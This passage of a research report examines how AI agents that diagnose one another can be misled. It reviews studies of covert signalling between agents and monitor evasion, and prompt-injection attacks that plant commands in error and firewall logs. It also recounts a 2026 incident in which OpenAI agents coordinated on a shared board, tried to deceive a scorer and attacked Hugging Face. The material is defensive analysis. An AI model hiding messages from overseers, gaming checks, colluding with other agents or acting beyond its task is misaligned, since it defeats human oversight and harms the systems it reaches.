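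The harm then occurs when someone acts on the report. If B accepts A's claim that the refund went through, the shop closes the case and the customer never gets the money. If B blames the payment service, engineers investigate a healthy system while A keeps choosing the wrong orders. Brown and colleagues' results make wrongly blaming a healthy service plausible, because on four of their five datasets a false note turned judges against good work more easily than it turned them in favor of bad work.

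Khalifa and colleagues point to a slower effect in agent training, where developers sometimes use judges' verdicts as rewards. If confident reasoning can mislead a judge, this training would reward agents for writing it, and later traces would become harder to judge.

A judge can be misled without anyone intending it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a worker and a judge that agree because both relied on the same outdated source. If A and B both read on a help page that repeated refund errors mean an outage, B's agreement would look like independent confirmation. The same paper argues that a judge adds most when it reads evidence the worker did not use. In the refund case, that evidence is the shop's record of the refund it made months earlier.

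## Experiments on hidden signals between agents

Anyone could read the misleading reasoning in the judge experiments. State might also carry covert signals, which an overseer would miss. People often confuse three things here.

A hidden place to write is a file or shared folder that overseers don't check. The text in it can be plain, as on the message board that OpenAI's agents shared in 2026, so an overseer who finds the place can read the messages. A hidden code, or steganography, puts a message into the wording of ordinary text that overseers do check. In trait transmission, a model trained on another model's output picks up a preference not mentioned in the output. Agent B could receive a message through a hidden place or a hidden code just by reading, but trait transmission requires somebody to retrain B.

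### What a hidden code requires

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) defines secret collusion as agents coordinating against their operator's rules and hiding this inside innocent-looking communication. The sender and receiver must agree on a set of possible messages, a way to encode one in text and a way to decode it. They can agree beforehand, or independently make the same choices because they seem obvious. Some codes that no statistical test can detect also need a shared secret key.

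Optimization will favor secret collusion, even if the agents have no intent to deceive, when collusion helps them reach their goal and they lose only if caught.

GPT-4 was not very good at hidden signaling. Two copies independently chose the same simple code about 56 percent of the time and the same complex one about 16 percent of the time. They coordinated without an overseer noticing in about 26 percent of attempts. In a staged insider-trading case, GPT-4 refused to reveal confidential information until the researchers gave it knowledge that the user shared and the overseer seemed to lack. Motwani and colleagues concluded that monitoring could probably contain the models of the time, but that models' ability to signal secretly was growing quickly.

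### How much models can hide

Later models can hide information in ordinary text on request, even without being given a code. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) credit this finding to *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs*, by Zolkowski and colleagues.

The hidden messages are usually short. In *NEST*, Karpov (2026) told 34 models how to hide a sequence of digits in the answer to an everyday question. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, but hid a four-digit sequence without error only 54 percent of the time. No model managed a sequence of 16 or more digits. Lists of separate single digits were easier, and Opus 4.5 hid eight of them perfectly. Another model, acting as a monitor, did not notice the hidden digits.

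Karpov also asked five models to solve problems while hiding their working. An attempt counted as a success only if the hidden answer was right, the monitor detected nothing, and the model failed the same problem both when answering immediately and after writing 400 meaningless tokens. The success rate never exceeded 11 percent for any combination of model and problem type, and was usually zero. The models had no private scratchpad, so a model that can plan its wording out of sight might hide more.

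If agent B is choosing among four possible causes of the failed refund, agent A would need to hide only log₂ 4 = 2 bits to signal which one to blame.

### Whether a model reads its own codes best

In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave three models identical texts with hidden messages. The models that wrote the texts had followed rules that left the exact form of the code open, and in 158 texts the message took a form that the rules had not specified. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote 153 of these texts and GPT-5.4-mini wrote the other five. When given both the text and the rule, Gemini recovered 157 of the 158 messages, GPT-5.4-mini recovered 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered one.

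This fits the idea that a model is the best reader of its own codes, but Gemini may just be a better reader in general, and there were too few texts from other models to distinguish the two explanations. Part of the gap arose because the other models didn't know the convention. On 72 texts by Gemini, Claude recovered 5 messages at first and 57 after the researchers explained how to extract them. GPT-5.4-mini improved from 16 to 30. An overseer running on a different model could therefore miss a message that it could read if told the convention.

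A model can recover a hidden message without reading it exactly. When Tailor and colleagues changed one character in each of 58 hidden messages, Gemini still returned the original in 44 cases, perhaps because it treated the change as a spelling mistake. When they replaced the whole message, Gemini returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases.

### A code that two agents work out for themselves

Dineen and colleagues gave their agents no code and told the sender not to disclose the secret. The sender worked for a security company and the receiver for its customer. In each round, only the sender knew which one of four network connections was malicious. The sender summarized a public report unrelated to the answer, a monitor checked the summary, and the receiver chose a connection to block. Both agents then learned whether the choice was right. They remembered earlier rounds, but their weights did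 not change.

The receiver was always OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time. For each sender, the table shows averages over ten games of 60 rounds. Blocked summaries count as failures.

| Sender | Correct choices at the end | Summaries the monitor let through |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.2% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.9% | 80% |
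| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.9% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8% | 10% |

The monitor also ran on Sol, but it saw only the report and one summary at a time. A receiver with no memory of earlier rounds did no better than chance with the same summaries from Sol. Giving it just the last eight rounds restored its accuracy to 95.6 percent. The code's meaning depended on the shared history, so a monitor that judges each message separately would miss it.

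For some sets of messages, Sol senders and receivers matched messages to secrets in the same way before they had ever interacted. When the researchers made the sender follow that matching, a new receiver's answers were all correct from the start.

The sender and receiver did not need to be the same model, since Sol read Terra's summaries almost as well as its own. In a simpler version of the game, Sol also decoded Claude Sonnet 5's signals well above chance, but Sonnet could not decode Sol's. So the receiver's skill seems to matter as well as its origin.

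The experiment's scoring favored collusion, because the agents scored only when the receiver blocked the right connection, which rewarded them for getting around the instruction to keep the secret.

### What paraphrasing removes

An operator could have another model rewrite A's notes before B reads them. Motwani and colleagues proved a limit on this defense. A perfect paraphrase removes every choice of wording but keeps the meaning, so the sender can still signal through its choice of what to say. The hidden message can then carry at most

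H = −Σ p(m) log₂ p(m)

bits, where p(m) is the probability of each meaning m that the sender might express. If A could truthfully mention any one of four equally likely details in its note, H is 2 bits, which is enough to point to one of four causes.

In practice, paraphrasing did a lot of damage to an existing code. When another Sol agent rewrote the final summaries in the ten Sol games, accuracy fell from 98.8 to 45 percent. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts these figures into bits. For a secret with K equally likely values and an error rate e, the information that gets through is at least

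log₂ K − h(e) − e log₂(K − 1), where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

With K = 4, this minimum falls from about 1.9 bits per summary to 0.14.

However, the agents could adapt to paraphrasing. In three new games with paraphrasing from the first round, they learned more slowly but ended at 75, 87.5 and 87.5 percent, compared with 100 percent in matching games without it. Those results correspond to at least 0.8 to 1.3 bits per summary. Three games is a small sample, but the results suggest that an operator shouldn't judge paraphrasing only by how well it breaks a code that formed without it.

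Rewriting can also damage the evidence. In one case, the paraphraser changed a statement that logs were available to say they were under active review. A similar change in the refund case could lead B to investigate the wrong cause. Summarizing should reduce the capacity for hidden signals further, because it also discards many of A's choices about which details to include, but none of these studies measured that effect. Summarizing would also discard some of the evidence B needs.

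### Traits passed on through training

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025, works through training, although it can look like a hidden code. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the usual procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). Researchers tell a teacher model to love an animal, such as owls, and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers. They then fine-tune a student model on the numbers, training it further so that its weights change, and ask for its favorite animal.

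*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that, in the original study, student models of a teacher model that preferred owls chose owls 48 percentage points more often than before. Teacher models trained to misbehave also passed on misaligned behavior through numbers.

The original effect depended on the teacher and student being the same model. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* (Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues, 2025) explored this limit. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) report that transfer between different models is possible when the training questions cover a wide range of subjects. But Gisler and colleagues point out that the texts in the cross-model experiments still contained hints of the trait, which a careful filter might find.

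The effect also depends on how the student is trained. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Transfer was strongest when this set was medium-sized, and it disappeared when they trained the whole model. Transfer also depended on the prompt. One student's answers named wolves 50 percent of the time when it had the same standing instructions as in training. With no standing instructions, the figure was 13 percent, close to the 9 percent before training. Calling the effect an artifact may be too strong, though, because Hu and colleagues changed how they trained the student and produced the effect in models that had not shown it before.

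None of this shows that B would acquire A's traits by reading a log. The students' weights changed because they were trained on thousands of examples, and reading a log does not change B's weights.

The numbers contain information about the trait, but it is hard to extract. Hu and colleagues built a method that uses access to the model's internals to search for the instructions most likely to have produced a dataset, and it identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. When they instead showed GPT-5.4-mini samples of the data and let it propose instructions over many rounds, it never named the animal in 20 runs. A Qwen model had written the numbers, and the test does not show whether a copy of that model would do better.

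The results would apply directly if the shop later trained B on A's traces. Paraphrasing the traces first might not help. Gisler and colleagues had a model that preferred dolphins paraphrase sentences about unrelated subjects. A student trained on these paraphrases chose dolphins 19 points more often than one trained on neutral paraphrases, and 18 points more often when the sentences insulted dolphins. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested, but the experiment suggests that an operator should not let A, or a copy of A, paraphrase the traces.

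A judge model can also pass on its traits through its scores when developers use those scores as training rewards. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student picked up the judge's trait only if both were the same model. A developer who ran A and B on the same model and trained A on B's verdicts would meet that condition.

### Transmission by reading alone

Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, tested whether a bias can spread between agents without any training. They first instructed a model to love each of 1,000 numbers and picked the numbers that most changed its favorite animal. They then told the first of six agents in a chain to love one of these numbers and to spread that love to the others. They excluded the rare conversations that mentioned the animal.

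With Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now old model, the bias spread but weakened from agent to agent. The second agent named lions 6.3 times as often after these conversations as after conversations about random numbers, and the sixth agent 2.1 times as often. At the sixth agent, the increase was still statistically significant for only three of the ten animals.

The effect on accuracy was tiny. On a test of common misconceptions, average scores differed by 0.4 to 1 percentage point between numbers chosen to make the agents more truthful and numbers chosen to make them less truthful.

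This is the closest evidence that reading alone can transmit a trait, but the agents were openly praising a number. An overseer would notice the odd enthusiasm, even without knowing its effect. The link between numbers and animals is also weak. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026) reports that the average correlation between a model's number-to-animal and animal-to-number associations was 0.11 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.08 for a 70-billion-parameter one. Two small Qwen models showed no positive correlation. Velmurugan adds that these measurements do not explain how traits transfer through training.

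### The special difficulty for diagnosis

Giving B access to A's state creates the channel. A code in A's notes works only if another agent reads them, and B's job is to read them closely. The operator cannot close the channel completely without ending the diagnosis. If B runs on the same model as A, the two probably interpret wording in similar ways, so the most convenient inspector may also be the one best able to pick up A's hidden signals.

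For a code to work, A must still have something to gain from sending a message and enough freedom to vary its wording or choice of details without arousing suspicion. A and B must share a convention that the overseer doesn't know. B must also act on the message, and the code tests provide little evidence that it would, because their receivers were either told to decode a message or rewarded for using it. B's task is to find the true cause of the failure, and a coded instruction to blame the payment service gives it no reason to comply. A plausible false explanation does give B a reason and needs no prior agreement, so it is the easier way to mislead an honest inspector.

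The risk is higher when the same two agents meet repeatedly. If B remembers earlier cases and both agents learn whether the shop accepted each diagnosis, they have much of what the Sol agents used to build their code. Clearing B's memory between cases would remove the shared history, but the agents could still use any convention they both find obvious.

An operator can also test for a code directly. When Dineen and colleagues swapped in a summary that the sender had written for a different secret, the receiver followed the substitute in all 160 decisions. The shop could reword A's notes, keep the facts the same, and check whether B's diagnosis changes. A change would show that the diagnosis depends on something other than the facts, but it would not prove that a code exists, since B might just be sensitive to phrasing.

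## Security demonstrations against diagnostic agents in use

In 2026, security researchers showed on commercial products that an outsider can plant a diagnosis just by writing to a log. Unlike a hidden code, this attack does not require two agents that share a convention. Such demonstrations can establish that an attack succeeds on software as companies install it, with the permissions they actually grant. They are poor evidence of how often the attack would succeed, because the researchers choose the setup, adjust the text until it works, and have little reason to publish their failures.

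The best-known demonstrations come from one company, Tenet Security, which sells protection against AI agents that go wrong. Tenet gains if the danger looks large and existing defenses look useless. Riley (2026), in *Ex-Cisco researchers launch Tenet Security to lock down rogue AI agents*, reported the company's commercial launch on 17 June, eight days after Tenet published its first attack.

### A fake error report

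Sentry is a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. When a page crashes in a visitor's browser, code in the page sends Sentry a report with a key that identifies the website's account. The key is public because anyone can read the page's code, but it only lets people send reports, not read them.

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes Agentjacking, the company's name for an attack that uses this key. The attacker copies the key from a website and sends Sentry an invented error. The error's text includes a section presented as its resolution, which contains a command to run. Later, a developer asks a coding agent to fix the open errors. The agent fetches them from Sentry through the Model Context Protocol and runs the invented error's command on the developer's computer with the developer's permissions.

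The attack depends on formatting marks that, according to The Hacker News (2026), the attacker puts into the error message and the names of data fields. When the agent receives the error, the planted section looks the same as guidance from Sentry. The agent still does what the developer asked, but it mistakes the attacker's text for Sentry's advice, much like the agents that Choi and colleagues deceived with forged emails.

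Tenet also told the agents in their standing instructions to treat tool output as untrusted, but they still ran the code. Barak Sternberg, Tenet's chief executive, told TechSpective (2026) that the agent finds the planted fix while investigating a problem and regards it as the result of its own reasoning, so a warning about outside data never seems to apply. This explanation is plausible, and it matches what Pasquini and colleagues saw when agents backed up a planted cause with details they had looked up. But Tenet inferred it from the agents' behavior and did not test it against simpler explanations, such as the agents forgetting or ignoring the warning.

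Tenet argues that an agent, unlike a developer, cannot check whether an error came from a real crash. This claim is too strong for a coding agent, which usually has the source code and could look for the place where the error supposedly occurred. The demonstration also has the same weakness as the log experiments, because the invented error had no real cause for the agent to find.

The developer in this scenario also asked for a repair, and the agent could run commands. A read-only inspector could not have run Tenet's code, but it might have recommended the command to someone who could.

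### What Tenet counted

Tenet found 2,388 organizations whose public Sentry keys could be used to submit a fake error. An organization is at risk only if it also has an agent that reads its Sentry errors and can run commands, and the count does not show how many do.

Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports separate and stronger evidence that agents acted: AI assistants at more than 100 organizations ran Tenet's test code, including one at a technology company worth about $250 billion. Tenet calls this controlled testing. It controlled the code, but the agents belonged to real companies that had set them up for their own work, so the result is hard to dismiss as a laboratory artifact. VPN Central's *Agentjacking Attack Can Trick AI Coding Agents Into Running Hacker-Controlled Code* adds that the tests carried notices identifying them as security research and collected limited technical details,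 not passwords or keys.

The success rate is harder to interpret. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, gives it as 85 percent across the most popular agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The news reports do not give the number of attempts. Some use the figure of 100 for the organizations tested, and others use it for the organizations where the code ran. Both could be true if, for example, the code ran at 102 of 120 organizations, which is 85 percent, but the rate could also refer to a different set of trials. Cases where the agent never opened the planted error may not have counted as failed attacks.

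### A blocked request in the firewall log

On 9 August, Tenet presented a second set of attacks, called Ghostjacking, at the DEF CON security conference in Las Vegas. One of them uses the log of a firewall offered by Cloudflare, a company that carries about a fifth of web traffic. The firewall blocks suspicious requests to a website and records them. The attacker sends a request that the firewall is certain to block, with planted text in the line that normally names the browser. The firewall blocks the request and copies that line into its log word for word.

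SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports that the text in the log imitated a security scanner's output and described a problem with the website's DNS records, the entries that direct visitors and email to the right computers. The agent could read the log through one connection and change the records through another. To fix the supposed problem, it pointed the records at the attacker's domain. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* adds that the agent then told the analyst who had asked for the review that the issue was resolved.

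SecurityWeek reports that the analyst asked for a review of the blocked event, while SC Media describes requests to review and fix errors. The difference matters for diagnosis because an agent that changes DNS records has gone beyond its task if it was asked only to review a log, but has done its task badly if it was asked to fix errors.

The attack worked nine times in ten against Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6. If this figure comes from ten attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 56 percent to nearly 100 percent. The same model never ran a planted command in Shah's tests, where the planted texts were less closely tailored to the task. A model's resistance to one set of texts therefore doesn't reliably predict its resistance to an attacker who adapts.

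Tenet showed one way to adapt an attack by running two AI sessions, one as attacker and one as target, with memory switched off so that neither knew about the other. Each time the target refused, the attacking session used the refusal to work out what wording the target would accept, until the attack succeeded. An agent that explains in detail why a log entry looks suspicious may therefore help a future attacker who can practice on a similar agent.

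A third platform, Datadog, monitors companies' software and also uses public keys. Tenet planted a false alert marked as an urgent diagnostic. When an engineer asked Claude Code to check for errors, it ran the attacker's code and gave away cloud credentials.

| Target | Exposure Tenet found | Evidence that agents acted |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry, read by a coding agent | 2,388 organizations with keys that accept planted errors | Agents at more than 100 organizations ran test code; 85% success |
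| Cloudflare's firewall log | 48 organizations with a possibly vulnerable setup, six of them in the Fortune 500 | Nine times in ten with Claude Code |
| Datadog's alerts | More than 2,700 public keys | Demonstrated with Claude Code, no rate reported |
| Sentry's own agent, then a coding agent | Not counted separately | Demonstrated with Cursor, no rate reported |

Exposure counts tend to grow as people repeat them. Using a firewall makes a company vulnerable only if the company also lets an agent read the firewall's log and act on it, and Tenet confirmed such a setup at only six Fortune 500 companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* opens with the claim that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable, apparently because 42 percent of them use Cloudflare and 48 percent use Datadog.

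### One agent's diagnosis as another agent's evidence

The last of the four attacks in the table is the closest to the refund case. Sentry has its own AI agent, Seer, which analyzes errors. The attacker again sends an invented error with a false resolution. When a developer asks Cursor to deal with the error, Cursor calls Sentry, and Seer reads the error first. Seer returns an analysis that presents the attacker's resolution as its own finding. Cursor trusts the finding and runs the attacker's code.

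Seer acts as an inspecting agent here. It reads the record of a failure and reports a cause and a fix, but changes nothing itself. Restricting Seer to read-only access would not have prevented this attack, because the attack only required Seer to read the error and write an analysis. The harm came from Cursor, which the attacker never communicated with directly.

The handoff removes the best clue that repair advice was injected, which is the field it came from. An agent that reads the raw error can detect repair advice in a field that a visitor's browser writes to, and GPT-4.1 seems to have caught some of the attacks by Pasquini and colleagues this way. After Seer restates the advice, it appears in an analysis from a tool that the company chose and pays for, and that analysis may contain no sign that the advice came from outside.

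It is less clear that the extra agent makes an attack more likely to succeed. Both agents have to fail:

P(code runs) = P(Seer adopts the fix) × P(Cursor acts, given Seer's finding).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Cursor obeys a raw error 85 percent of the time, that Seer adopts the fix 70 percent of the time, and that Cursor obeys Seer 95 percent of the time. The chain then succeeds about 67 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for the direct attack. Seer would have stopped some attacks and made the others harder to recognize. If Seer adopted nearly everything it read, the chain could succeed more often than the direct attack.

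Tenet's demonstration can't show whether Seer's endorsement mattered, because Cursor was already among the agents that followed raw errors in June and might have run the code anyway. To measure the endorsement's effect, a researcher would have to give Cursor the same fix many times with and without it, and compare the results. The experiments in which judges deferred to a supposed expert suggest that the endorsement does matter, but the false notes in those experiments claimed human authority.

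The refund case would have the same structure if the shop passed B's report directly to a repair agent. A person who approves each change could interrupt the chain, but would need to see which parts of the diagnosis depend on the customer's unverified claims.

### How the vendors responded

On 3 June, Tenet told Sentry about the first attack. According to Tenet, Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix its cause, calling it "technically not defensible". Sentry added a filter that blocks one string from Tenet's test, but an attacker could avoid it by changing the text.

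Sentry's position has some merit. Visitors' browsers must be able to report errors, and a web page cannot keep a key secret, so Sentry has no reliable way to tell a real crash from an invented one. It could perhaps stop text inside an error from imitating the layout of its own guidance, but the false explanation would remain, and Pasquini's attacks worked without such imitation.

Tenet reported the later attacks to Sentry, Datadog and Cloudflare in June and said at the conference that everything fixable had been fixed. It also said the platforms accept that they cannot close the underlying gap themselves, so it is unclear what Cloudflare and Datadog changed. Anthropic fixed a separate flaw that Tenet had found in its Claude Desktop app, which allowed a malicious document to get data past the app's network restrictions. The app accepted a credential from someone else's account, which was a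 conventional bug that an ordinary patch could fix.

Sternberg compares the situation to the early years of cloud computing, before providers and customers had agreed who was responsible for what. Sentry cannot observe what a customer's agent does with an error once the error leaves Sentry's servers, and Anthropic doesn't know enough about each customer's business to tell a legitimate installation from a malicious one. Adam Gavish of Google's security team similarly writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (2026) that indirect prompt injection is not a problem that a company solves and then leaves behind.

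*From Black Hat to DEF CON*, a conference review by Huntress, another security company, attributes the danger to combining untrusted text with the power to act. Tenet recommends limiting that power by blocking the agent's access to the outside network by default and having a person approve every command. It released a free tool that does both for Cursor and Claude Code. This advice weakens Tenet's claim that nothing catches these attacks, because by its own account blocking the network is enough to stop the attacker's download and the theft of data. Blocking the network would probably not have stopped the agent from changing the DNS records, because it did so through a Cloudflare connection it was supposed to have.

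In October, Cloudflare (2026) described its agents for analyzing security alerts, though not in reply to Tenet. In that system, ordinary code collects the evidence, models interpret it, and human analysts receive recommendations.

### An agent that sorts failed software tests

Vladimir Mikhalev, an independent engineer, tested a more restricted kind of agent in November (*Cypress Failures Are Untrusted Input to the AI Agent Triaging Them*, 2026). Mikhalev built a small web page for orders and an agent that reads the page's failed tests and posts a summary for the team. This was a test setup rather than a product in use, but Mikhalev published how often each model failed, which Tenet's demonstrations mostly leave out.

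The planted text was a delivery note on an order. A test failed because the page did not shorten the note to 40 characters as it should have. The testing tool, Cypress, then reported the expected and actual text, including all 407 characters of the note. The note began with a delivery instruction, followed by instructions for the AI assistant to leave the failure out of its summary as a known glitch, send the details of the failure to an outside address, and use tools it didn't need.

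Three open models each assessed failures 165 times, over 55 runs. One acted on the note in 156 cases (95 percent), and the other two did so in 12 and 9 (7 and 5 percent). Every trial used the same note, so the results show how consistently each model reacted to it, not how the models would react to other texts. The setup ran without graphics processors, which suggests that the models were small.

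The note gave open instructions, which had failed against the agents Pasquini and colleagues tested. It may have worked here because the models were weaker, or because it also offered a plausible reason to ignore the failure. Tests that fail at random are common, and people sorting failures spend much of their time deciding which to ignore.

The two models that rarely obeyed the note still copied it into nearly every summary. The adoption rate q in the epidemic model includes repetition, so their q was almost as high as the first model's. A second agent reading the summaries would have received the customer's instructions even when the summarizing agent had not followed them.

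None of the attempts caused the harm the note asked for. The agent had no passwords or keys for the testing service, the team's chat or the servers. It could only read the failed run through a restricted interface and post one message through a separate program, the notifier, so it had no way to carry out an order to contact an outside address.

Those limits protect against theft better than against a false report. Mikhalev points out that leaving a failure out of the summary can make a blocked release look ready, which requires no network access. To prevent this, the project requires the notifier to write the facts, which presumably means that the list of failed tests does not depend on the model. This works when the facts are test results, but in the refund case the important fact is the cause of the failure, which no simple program could fill in.

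Mikhalev rejected filtering the failure messages, because a filter strict enough to remove instructions would also remove the details that the agent needs.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

These demonstrations don't measure how often criminals attempt such attacks. Google (2026) looked for injections in Common Crawl, an archive of the public web with two to three billion pages in each monthly snapshot. It first used software to search for typical phrases, such as orders to ignore instructions. It then used its Gemini model to judge whether each passage was out of place on its page, and people checked the results.

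Most of the initial matches were harmless articles about prompt injection. The real injections were mainly pranks, attempts to make AI assistants promote a business, and requests that AI systems stay away. A few tried to steal data or delete the reader's files, but most of these were crude and looked like experiments by individual site owners. The malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, though Google does not give the number of pages. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* also reports work by the security company Forcepoint, which found the same templates on several sites and took them as a sign of organized tools. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated coordinated campaigns.

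Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) reports that detections of longer malicious texts rose about fivefold between March and May, to nearly 1 percent of the prompts the company observed, which implies about 0.2 percent in March. The researchers infer a rise in indirect injection because longer texts are more typical of attacks hidden in documents or aimed at agents. A headline in Check Point's *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape* presents a fivefold rise in indirect prompt injections as fact, and only the text beneath it mentions the longer malicious texts. The increase could also come from better detection, or from customers pasting longer documents into their AI tools.

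Neither figure covers error logs or agents' traces. Google's search also began with well-known phrases, so it would have missed the plausible false explanations that worked best on diagnosing agents. A company could run a similar search on its own logs, where planted text stays on record, but it would also struggle to find false causes written in ordinary maintenance language, because they have no typical phrase to search for.

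## The 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents shared a message board

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents drew one another into a real attack without any outsider planting text. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for each other, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

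Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, studied the agents' behavior at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), was published on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report.

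### From notes to an attack

The agents began sharing notes during training in May, according to OpenAI. One that lacked a file for its task left a note in a shared internal service asking others to upload it, and other agents started leaving notes there too. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an evaluation whose agents were using such a message board, but they decided not to stop it. Heavy agent activity crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July.

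On 8 July, an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 started a new board and asked for help with a task it considered impossible. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting. They soon worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and some hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. One agent posted working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, and hundreds of agents joined the attack the next day. Early on 12 July, many stopped running for reasons the investigators could not determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents a week later.

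By then the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The messages were in heavily abbreviated English, not a hidden code.

Agents that researchers believe to be OpenAI's used DSEWiki, a public but nearly abandoned German programming wiki, as a message board for about two months, Fortune (2026) reports. They traded answers to a timed test, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), and volunteers have since found more such sites. In Willison's timeline, a human moderator cleaned up the first posts on 2 June. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. When they noticed someone deleting pages, they warned one another and made backup copies.

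### How newcomers took up the work

Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face began. More than 90 percent joined the attack, though some may have taken part only briefly. The share had been about 20 percent until one agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. Another agent repeated the result and posted it, and most of the others joined within hours.

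Few of the agents that joined were following orders. The investigators had AI models classify why 100 agents joined around the busiest hour, based on the agents' reasoning. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
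| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labor | 25 |
| A way to reset the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not check these classifications in detail. If they are roughly right, most agents read about an opportunity and connected it to a goal they already had. In that case, the posts worked much like the false explanations in the log experiments, which succeeded because they helped the reader with its own task.

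Seeing what other agents were doing also weakened agents' objections. One agent recognized that attacking outside systems was beyond its task, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents also copied each other's habits. One looked at another's personal inbox on the board seven minutes after the inbox appeared and made its own, although nobody had told it to.

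The 90 percent figure is not an estimate of q, the adoption rate in the epidemic model, because the agents already had a strong motive. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board came from that group. About 95 percent of the agents also ran on one internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The investigators' main set of transcripts included only agents that had used the board, so they had no comparison group of agents that had equally hopeless tasks but never saw the board.

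The board greatly increased d, the number of readers that one affected agent can reach. If each affected agent's posts reach 500 others, R₀ exceeds 1 when q exceeds 0.2 percent. In practice, agents did not read every message because the list became very long.

### Work passed to successors

About ten hours after the board started, a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself to PHASEONE10841, which sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. After reading the file, the new agent reasoned that it did not need to inspect a certain piece of source code because PHASEONE10841 had already done so. This is the episode in the incident most similar to agent B reading agent A's notes. The new agent read a finished record and accepted a conclusion without checking it, which saves time if the conclusion is right but otherwise preserves the mistake.

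In the handover, PHASEONE10841 also told its successor that the scorer would check how an agent had obtained its flag. Agents had inferred this from the paper that introduced ExploitGym, but as far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI's version had no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had worked out. The successor instead organized a large effort to deceive the supposed check. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had at some point received work that originated with the successor.

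Agents on the board did correct some false claims. When several blamed memory errors for unexplained restarts of their environments, others reported restarts without such errors, and the theory lost support. Agents also quickly refuted one confident forecast of the next restart, although a later wrong forecast persuaded some to speed up their plans. These corrections were probably possible because agents could observe restarts, whereas the scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped. In Wang's experiments on planted facts, false claims also lasted longest when the model had nothing to check them against.

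According to OpenAI, on 19 July agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the shared service. Deleting the text does not necessarily end its influence. OpenAI erased the first board on 6 July, but training had already rewarded agents for using improvised channels, and OpenAI thinks this made the idea of a new board more obvious to them.

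### Persuading agents to accept a cost

Some of the board's experiments needed an agent willing to ruin its own run. The successor appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left. They sometimes argued that a "poisoned" agent, one that had already seen its flag by cheating, had nothing to lose because the scorer would fail it anyway.

An agent called KAM1196A promised to take part in one of these experiments, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent replied that KAM1196A was already poisoned, that the result would save hundreds of others, and that it should honor its commitment. KAM1196A reasoned that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget but fairness favored going ahead. It apparently went ahead, though Wijk and colleagues are not certain. In another case, a coordinator approved an experiment on the condition that the agent accept "permadeath",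 and the agent agreed. A third agent hesitated to give up its very large remaining budget, but the others talked it into ending its run.

The recruiters' argument was wrong, because a poisoned agent already had a flag that would apparently have passed. Nothing suggests that the recruiters were lying. They shared the board's mistaken belief about the scorer, which made it seem that a poisoned agent would lose nothing by making the sacrifice.

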